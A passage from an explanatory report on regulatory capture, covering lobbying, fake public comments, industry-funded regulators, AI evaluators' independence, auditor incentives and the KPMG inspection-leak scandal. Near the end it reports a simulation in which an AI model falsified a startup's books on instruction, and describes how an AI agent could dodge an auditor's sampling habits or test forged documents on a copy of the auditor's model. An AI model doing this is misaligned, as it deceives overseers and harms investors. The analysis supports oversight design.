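For example, a growing local oil industry could lead both to more oil-company charity and to the local member's seat on the energy committee. The drop in donations after members leave counts against this explanation, since the industry is still there. It is harder to rule out that members ask companies for the donations, in which case the companies are giving in to pressure from members rather than trying to influence them. The study also doesn't show that any member changed a vote.

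In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues studied the comments that companies and nonprofits send to federal agencies about proposed rules. They found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company gave it a grant. Its comments were also more similar in wording to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment.

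Officials give weight to agreement between independent parties. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new rule would raise rents. A landlord says it would, but landlords would say so whether or not it was true, so the estimate stays at 50%. Then a housing charity says the same. If such charities say this 80% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the official should raise the estimate to 73%. But if the charity is repeating the landlord's view in return for a grant, the estimate should stay at 50%.

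The grant may not have changed the charity's mind, though. A company that expects a new rule may look for charities that already share its view and fund them so they can speak up. This is closer to Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free staff work. The charity's view is then sincere, but officials still hear more of it than they otherwise would. The finding about agencies is the weakest of the three, because an agency may repeat an argument in order to reject it. A study by Love of 854 federal rules, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

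An AI agent could plausibly match thousands of small charities to upcoming rules, a task that would take a foundation's staff far too long. An agency could also use AI to check each commenter against foundations' tax returns, but that would miss any money paid through a 501(c)(4).

### Invented supporters

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. New York's attorney general reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the proposal were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign supporting repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Marketing firms were supposed to get real people's consent by offering rewards such as gift cards, but they made up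 most of it. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies knew this, although the companies had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. A 19-year-old college student had also used software to send 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

The broadband companies paid for names, since the text was easy to supply even then. AI-written text would mainly help hide such a campaign. Researchers and agencies find mass campaigns by looking for identical or nearly identical comments, and a language model can word each one differently. But the benefit may be small. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules, which is as it should be, because agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes.

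Detailed comments seem to matter more. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match them to changes in the rules. Among the matched comments, agencies directly adopted the commenter's wording in about 11% of cases where they modified a provision and 26% where they added one. Some agencies may have planned the change before reading the comment.

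Spangher and colleagues also asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that human commenters had made. The models' feedback was more general than the human comments, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed most often with comments from government bodies and industry, and least often with those from labor unions. If many people draft their comments with the same few models, agencies could hear more of industry's view even if no company arranged it.

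The gap in quality might not hold for AI-run companies. An AI-run trucking company, for example, would give its agent years of its own cost data, so its comments could be as specific as anyone's. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyze comments, so a company could also tailor its comments to that software.

### Who brings evidence about AI

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is the opposite of what Wagner's account of information capture would predict, which is that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses mostly cited websites. They were not unusual in citing their own work, but about 64% of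 their citations to their own research were to papers not yet peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They add that AI companies have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony. The study also sorts commenters by where they work rather than by who funds them. A university center or nonprofit that depends on an AI company's grants counts as a university or a nonprofit, so the study couldn't detect the pattern in *Hall of Mirrors*. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so industry evidently submits some of its evidence through other groups, in this case openly.

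### Would an AI agent have to register as a lobbyist?

Comments sent in answer to an official notice don't count as lobbying under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Private messages to members of Congress and senior officials generally do, but only if a lobbyist is responsible for them. The act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who, over three months, spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. A company that lobbies for itself has to register only if it employs such a person and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold since 2025.

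An AI agent is almost certainly not an "individual" under the act. The act separately defines "person or entity" to cover both individuals and corporations, which suggests that "individual" means a human being. The Supreme Court read the word that way in another statute in 2012 (*Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*), and a federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law. No court appears to have considered the question for lobbying. On this reading, a company whose only lobbyist is an AI agent could write to every member of Congress each week without having to file a report.

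A court might instead treat the agent as a tool, like a program that sends form letters, and attribute its messages to whoever directs it. The 20% test would limit how much this helps. A full-time employee works about 520 hours in a quarter, so the threshold is 104 hours. An employee who takes five minutes to approve each message the agent writes could send 1,200 in a quarter, spending 100 hours on them, and still not count as a lobbyist. The test made sense when contacting many officials took a lot of someone's time.

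If a company already employs a registered human lobbyist, its reports should include what it spends on the AI agent, because the act covers research and preparation as well as contacts. But the agent might cost too little for the amount to stand out. In a Delaware AIC, the owner's records would include the agent's messages, but the public would have no right to read them.

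## Regulators and evaluators paid or staffed by industry

Besides lobbying and submitting comments, some organizations supply their overseers with money, staff or information. This support can make an overseer lose its independence, meaning its freedom to reach and report an unwelcome finding without harm to itself. The size of that harm depends mostly on whether the organization can withdraw its support.

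Suppose two agencies each collect $4 million a year from a different large company. Only the second agency's company can switch to another agency, and a harsh report would raise the chance that it does by 25 percentage points. The report would then cost the second agency an expected $1 million a year and the first agency nothing, although both companies pay the same amount. The same calculation applies to other things an agency could lose, such as access to records.

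### Fees that drug companies can't avoid

A user fee is a charge that regulated firms pay to fund their regulator. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. An application with clinical data costs more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating human drugs.

A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it. No other agency can approve drugs for the American market, so a company with a rejected drug will still bring its next one to the FDA. The fee therefore gives the agency little reason to be lenient in any single case, and the same is true of the Delaware committee's application fee.

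Drug companies have more leverage as a group, because the law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how quickly the agency will review applications. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose much of its review staff, so it needs an agreement that the industry will support.

The resulting deadlines may have affected drug safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the deadlines may be to blame rather than the fees, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would also have to rush.

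### Countrywide changes its regulator

An American bank's charter, its license to operate, determines which agency supervises it, and banks can change charters. In November 2006 the country's biggest mortgage lender, Countrywide Financial, said it wanted to turn its bank into a savings bank, or thrift. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006), the switch would give it one regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), instead of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose capital guidelines were stricter. The OTS announced its approval the following March in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007).

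Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change aligned the company's supervision with its "strategic objectives", according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*. The official inquiry into the financial crisis later attributed the change to the OCC's closer scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's criticism of a kind of mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. A 2008 press report, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices*, adds that the OTS promised more flexible oversight and competed with other agencies for large banks because their fees funded it.

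The OCC was also funded by bank fees, so Countrywide paid for its own supervision both before and after the move. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued that both agencies held back because a bank they punished might take its fees elsewhere. The group campaigns against predatory lending and then wanted a new consumer agency, but the size of the fees supports its argument. One thrift, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. It collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

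Countrywide moved to a regulator that was already lenient, so the move wasn't capture as defined here. But if agencies became more lenient to keep other banks from leaving, that would have been capture. The move probably did little to cause Countrywide's downfall, because the company had already made many of its bad loans and agreed to sell itself to Bank of America ten months later. Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis.

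An AI-run company could probably move to another jurisdiction more easily than a bank could. It may have no branches and few employees, and an agent could compare every state's rules and prepare the filings in an afternoon. This is conjecture, but Delaware's officials are already thinking about competition between jurisdictions for such companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that AI businesses will go offshore without a suitable law.

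### The same bank under two regulators

If banks with lenient regulators fail more often, leniency may have weakened them, or weak banks may have looked for lenient regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found a way to separate these two explanations. Since the mid-1990s, many state-chartered banks have alternated between state and federal examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

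The schedule decides who examines the bank next, so neither the bank nor the examiner can choose the other. The researchers compared each bank's ratings under one examiner with its ratings under the other, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. A bank's health changes from year to year, but across thousands of examinations from 1996 to 2010, bad years should have come before state visits about as often as before federal ones. A consistent gap in the ratings is therefore most likely due to the examiners.

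Federal examiners were much tougher. In the paper's 2013 draft, they made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Some banks also seem to have improved their accounts before a federal visit, which would mean the true gap is larger. The rotation covers only banks that were in good condition at their last examination, so the result may not hold for banks already in trouble.

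Tough examiners aren't necessarily right, but states with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. This second finding is less secure because it compares different states, and a weak local economy could cause both leniency and bank failures. Examiners' leniency was also related to which states banks chose to enter or move to.

Local unemployment was the largest factor in the leniency, and small budgets and staffs also contributed. The researchers found no sign that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State examiners apparently went easy on banks partly to protect the local economy, and banks can benefit from this without trying to influence the examiners. An AI-run company with few employees would get less of this protection, since closing it would put few people out of work. A state that relied on such companies for tax revenue might protect them anyway.

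### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on their own planes. Boeing employees check designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

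*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the test, but none told the agency. No rule required them to, and they may have thought Boeing had dealt with the problem. But in a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

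This arrangement resembles Tirole's model, in which a supervisor can hide evidence, except that here the supervised company also employs the supervisor. Boeing couldn't choose another regulator, but it could damage the career of an employee doing FAA work who delayed a plane. The FAA can take delegated work back, and in 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX planes. It returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025. Under a 2020 law, the employees Boeing selects for this work also need the FAA's approval, but Boeing still decides their pay.

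An AI-run organization might use one agent to inspect the work of others. The inspecting agent would have no salary to lose, but the organization could retrain or replace it after an unwelcome report more easily than it could fire an engineer. Shen and colleagues' teams of agents also remained less ethical than single agents, even with added reviewers. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by supplying and controlling the inspecting agent, though nobody has tested this.

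### AI evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and misconduct, and developers have mostly been free to choose which evaluators get access. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

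Some evaluators have taken developers' money. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written by the research group Epoch AI to test models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing the arrangement until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model with a record score on the test. Nobody showed that the score was wrong, and Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check. But readers of the first results couldn't take the funding into account.

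Other evaluators depend on developers without being paid by them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. The British government funds AISI, but AISI has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to share the next model.

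Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and recommended independent funding for people who work on AI policy. Such funding would have helped Epoch, but it wouldn't give METR or AISI a right of access to AI companies. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for that right in September 2026, arguing in a letter published by ARI (2026) that audits must be mandatory because companies can limit what voluntary commitments cover.

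Requiring an audit doesn't settle who chooses the auditor. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The payment rule would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it would do less to stop an evaluator from being lenient to keep next year's contract. An evaluator who expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for five years has $10 million at stake, even if this year's fee is fixed.

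Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have made developers hire evaluators licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Evaluators would then have to worry about the government as well as the developers who hire them, because the government could revoke their licenses if they were too lenient. But if developers can choose among several licensed evaluators, they can still look for the most lenient one, much as Countrywide did.

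### What industry money and staff provide

Fees have made drug reviews much faster. Congress's investigative agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Patients who need a new drug benefit from this as much as its maker does. The office also found that more drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons after the fees began, but the size of the increase depended on which years it compared. Ernst Berndt and colleagues found no significant change in withdrawals in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005).

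Delegation saves public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking over all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Companies presumably pass some of these costs on to customers, so the public still pays part of them, but people who fly or take the drugs pay more than other taxpayers. Delegation also draws on people who know the product. Few people outside Boeing know its planes as well as the engineers who design them.

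The argument from expertise seems weaker for AI. Developers know their own models best, but OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no company can replicate. There are also far fewer companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five developers of the most advanced models and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. However, the government would need enough staff to keep up with every new model, and it would have to hire many of them from the developers.

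### Officials who later work for industry

The movement of staff between an overseer and the organizations it oversees is called the revolving door. De Chiara and Schwarz's model explains how the hope of a job could make an official lenient. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann looked for such leniency among American patent examiners and found that they granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

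Favors are a more likely explanation for the examiners' leniency than firms hiring examiners who already shared their view of what deserves a patent. The examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were hiring. The patents they granted tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), they traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in these cases, though some tests showed signs of leniency. Ambition could explain part of the result, because the hardest-working lawyers may both win more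 cases and get better job offers.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A firm whose business is obtaining patents gains directly from a generous examiner, and it is hard to prove that any one patent was a favor. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants to hire lawyers who can win such cases, and a lawyer can show that skill publicly by winning them for the SEC. The revolving door therefore seems most dangerous where the future employer benefits from the official's decisions and outsiders can't easily judge those decisions.

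Officials also leave for other reasons. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used published résumés to follow bank regulators' careers and found that more left for private jobs during booms, when banks had more to offer.

AI evaluators' work has features of both cases. A strict evaluator can build a reputation by publicly exposing a dangerous model. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a mild report was a favor to the developer, and the developers who might hire the evaluator benefit directly from mild reports. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI evaluators' careers.

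### Examiners who work inside the company

Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervision had failed. Beim's team interviewed staff and found that many examiners were too deferential to the banks. One person reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Examiners relied on the banks for information and thought that confrontation would make it harder to get.

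The banks didn't pay these examiners but could make their work harder by being slow or unhelpful with information. Examiners who spent every day among bankers could also come to share their outlook, as Kwak suggested. Part of the problem lay within the New York Fed, where staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim's evidence consists of interviews after a disaster, so it can't show that visiting examiners would have done better. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the Federal Reserve's examiners were tougher than their state counterparts, but they visited much smaller banks.

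The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the strongest of three bills before Congress. The other two, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, rely on independent verification organizations. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model, so a developer couldn't escape a bad finding by changing evaluators. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

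A separate proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place examiners inside AI companies, following the example of banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, so they would depend less on the company's goodwill than Beim's examiners did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

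Access is of little use to examiners if their own agency discourages criticism. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked bank regulators to drop new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

In an AI-run organization, an examiner would have few people to befriend and could read the agents' records directly. But the records of even one busy agent could be too long for a person to read, so the examiner might ask the agent for a summary. The organization would then again control what the examiner learns. Examiners could avoid this by searching the records with software that the organization didn't choose and can't alter.

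## How clients win over their auditors

Countrywide had to change its charter to get a new regulator, but a company that wants a new auditor can hire one. American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to pay an outside accounting firm to check its accounts each year. The company prepares the accounts. The auditor tests a sample of the records behind them, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and decides whether managers' estimates, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, are reasonable. It gives a clean opinion if it concludes that the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. It can add a going-concern warning if it seriously doubts that the company will survive another year.

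Investors rely on auditors' opinions, but few would pay for one, since each could wait for another investor to pay. Charging the company spreads the cost over all its shareholders. Honest managers benefit too, because investors pay more for shares in a company whose accounts they believe.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that the American system makes true independence virtually impossible. It cites evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Since 2002, a committee of outside directors has had to hire the auditor, but audit staff still spend their days with the managers whose work they check.

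### When giving way pays

The standard account of an auditor's incentives comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), as summarized in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986). An auditor spends much of the first year learning the client's business. Later audits cost it less, so it can profit from them without a newcomer undercutting it. The auditor loses that profit if the client leaves. But if it approves false accounts to keep the client and someone finds out, it may lose its other clients as well.

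Let *π* be the yearly profit from the client, *n* the number of years it would stay, *r* the interest rate, *p* the chance of discovery and *L* what discovery would cost the auditor. If the client would certainly leave after a refusal, the auditor gains by giving way when

*π*/(1 + *r*) + *π*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *π*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ > *p* × *L*

The left side is the present value of the future profit. Suppose a client brings in $1 million a year for ten years. At 8% interest that is worth $6.7 million today. If discovery would cost a large accounting firm $200 million and the chance of it is 5%, the expected loss is $10 million and the firm should refuse. Consulting work that doubles the profit would reverse the answer, and so would a smaller firm with only $50 million to lose:

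| Auditor | Future profit from the client | Expected loss | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large firm, audit only | $6.7 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| Large firm, audit and consulting | $13.4 million | $10 million | Give way |
| Small firm, audit only | $6.7 million | $2.5 million | Give way |

The client may be bluffing. If refusing raised the large firm's chance of losing the consulting client by only 50 percentage points, its expected loss from refusing would be $6.7 million instead of $13.4 million, and it should refuse after all.

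Auditors often offer a low first-year price to win a client. In the example, a firm could bid up to $6.7 million below cost and still break even over the following ten years. Once the firm has taken that loss, it can recover the money only by keeping the client. People dislike writing off an investment, so the loss may influence the firm's decision even though only future profit should matter. Moore and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether low first-year prices make auditors more willing to go along with clients.

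### Do fees make auditors lenient?

In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Such services had made up 66% of the large accounting firms' revenue the year before. According to Moore and colleagues, the firms lobbied hard and sharply increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to back down. The final rule let most of the consulting continue but made companies disclose what they paid for it.

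In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that going-concern warnings had no significant link to consulting fees, audit fees or total fees.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for leniency in the local offices of the five largest firms, because a single client matters more to an office than to the whole firm. No client made up as much as 0.2% of the sales its firm audited nationwide, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales its local office audited. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash, those that mattered most to their office were more likely to get a going-concern warning. The likely reason is that *L* also grows with the client, since investors in a large company that fails can sue for huge sums. However, the study estimated each client's importance from the logarithm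 of its sales, which shrinks the difference between a giant client and a small one, so it may have missed the most dependent offices. Francis sent the paper to the SEC as evidence on the proposed ban. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, which is a reason to want other studies but not to dismiss this one.

Going-concern warnings are also a blunt measure, which *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* mentions as one possible reason why studies find no effect. In the Reynolds and Francis sample, about 9% of companies got a warning. A simple comparison of two equal groups would need roughly 2,400 companies in total to reliably detect a fall from 9% to 6%, and about 24,000 to detect a fall from 9% to 8%. These studies are therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, by Biswas,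 Griffin and Lont, did find that higher consulting fees went with fewer warnings around 2002, when companies also had to correct their accounts more often.

Clients paid every auditor in these studies, so the studies compare larger payments with smaller ones. Credit ratings allow a comparison between agencies paid by the companies they rate and agencies paid by investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

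After issuers began paying Standard & Poor's, the increase in its ratings was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or had weaker credit. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than it fits the possibility that issuers started giving the agency better information, which could justify higher ratings. It seems to be the strongest evidence that payment by the overseen company matters, although a rating is an opinion about the future and leaves more room for generosity than an audit does.

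### Honest auditors who lean toward the client

DeAngelo describes an auditor who knows the accounts are false and decides whether to say so. Moore, Bazerman and their colleagues think most auditors who favor a client instead believe their own conclusions, because people who want a particular answer notice the evidence for it and examine the rest more critically.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as when a company should count revenue. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a gap that would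 arise by chance about 4% of the time. When the auditors gave their own figures instead, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Nobody's fee depended on the answers, and the participants had reason to be careful because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after auditing Enron. The experiment may therefore understate the bias in a real audit. However, it is only one study with a modest effect, and real auditors have colleagues who review their work.

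In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that experts valued at $14 million. They then privately estimated its value and earned a bonus if they came close to the experts' figure. On average, sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Both groups thought their role had moved their estimate by less than $1 million. How the researchers paid them had no significant effect on the private estimates, so limiting fees might not remove this kind of bias.

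Pressure can also backfire. Newswise describes a study by Salterio and Koch in which experienced auditors proposed smaller corrections when a client pushed them openly. But if the pressure became strong enough to threaten their self-image as independent professionals, they proposed larger ones. A patient, pleasant client may therefore get more concessions than one that makes threats.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

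In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron's board later investigated the partnerships the company had used to hide debts and losses. The board found that Andersen had failed in its professional duties and had earned $5.7 million in fees for its work on those partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Andersen replied that the board was shifting the blame to protect itself and Enron's managers, a fair concern, though it didn't make the findings wrong.

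The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Under DeAngelo's condition, Andersen should have refused. One explanation is that Enron was a huge client for the partners in Houston, so they had more to gain than the firm did. Andersen had an internal standards group to deal with this problem, but senior people overruled it on Enron.

Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation: auditors give way a little more each year. In the first year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done. In this explanation, nobody has to choose fraud at the start. It is a hypothesis about Andersen that the firm's records don't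 prove. One argument for rotating audit firms is that a new firm would have no past decisions to defend.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. It picks a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits.

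KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted, reports that before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. At lunch on Sweet's first day at KPMG, David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, asked him whether a certain bank was on the list. Sweet testified that the next day Middendorf told him to remember who was paying him. Sweet handed over the list within days. KPMG had already locked the files of nearly all those audits, so it used the list mainly to prepare partners for the inspectors' questions.

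The firm also hired Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector whom Sweet had recommended. In March 2016 her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, angry at missing a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The SEC alleged in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* that Wada was seeking a job at KPMG at the time of the leak. KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients, but this time the list arrived within the 45 days that auditors had to finish assembling their files. Senior staff went through the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the purpose, one partner told the teams on 35 bank audits that the review was routine.

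KPMG's results improved so much that one of the partners involved worried about how to explain a relapse if the leaks stopped. The inspectors did not criticize how KPMG checked banks' general reserves for bad loans, previously a persistent weakness, and they picked out two of the altered audits as models of quality. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits from the same cycle and found deficiencies in these checks in six of them. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but it suggests that the firm had improved its files rather than its auditing.

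In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 clients. Middendorf called it "too good not to use." But a partner who was warned about her audit suspected where the warning had come from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB.

KPMG paid $50 million, partly for unrelated cheating on training exams. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and four others pleaded guilty. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that advance news of a regulator's plans is not "property" under the wire-fraud law. The government then conceded that it had not proved its case against Middendorf and Wada, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Courts have also thrown out the guilty pleas, including Holder's, after she had served eight months in prison (Bloomberg Government's *One-time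 PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024). The wire-fraud law is now a weak defense against leaks of this kind.

KPMG was trying to influence the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors that check banks, so misleading it also leaves the banks' investors less safe. Wada's hope of a job at KPMG fits De Chiara and Schwarz's model, but most of the inspectors were honest and applied their usual standards to files KPMG had altered. This falls short of capture because the PCAOB's judgment did not change permanently.

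### When the client is run by AI agents

An AI-run company could learn what its auditor tends to check. KPMG tried this in 2015, when it paid a consultant to predict which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. A company's agent could build a similar model from records of the auditor's past requests. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 invoices are false. An auditor who picks 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. But if the agent has noticed that the auditor always skips invoices under $1,000, it can keep the false ones below that amount, which reduces the chance to zero. Selecting at random from all the invoices would prevent this, and an auditor with its own AI tools might check all 10,000.

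The agent would also prepare nearly every document the auditor sees. A person who invents a sale may forget the delivery note or get a date wrong, but an agent could produce a full set of consistent documents. Some agents would falsify records if told to, as GPT-5.5 did when it removed a founder's payment from a startup's books in Lynch and colleagues' simulation. Matching documents would then be weaker evidence than they are today, so auditors would need more evidence from outside the company. For example, they could get a balance directly from the bank, which the auditor of the German company Wirecard neglected to do for years.

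If the auditor uses AI, the client's agent may run on the same model. The agent would then share the auditor's blind spots, and it could test its documents on its own copy of the model and rewrite them until the copy flagged nothing. This would be much like seeing the auditor's checklist in advance, without having to steal it. An auditor could make this harder by using a different developer's model and keeping the model's instructions secret.

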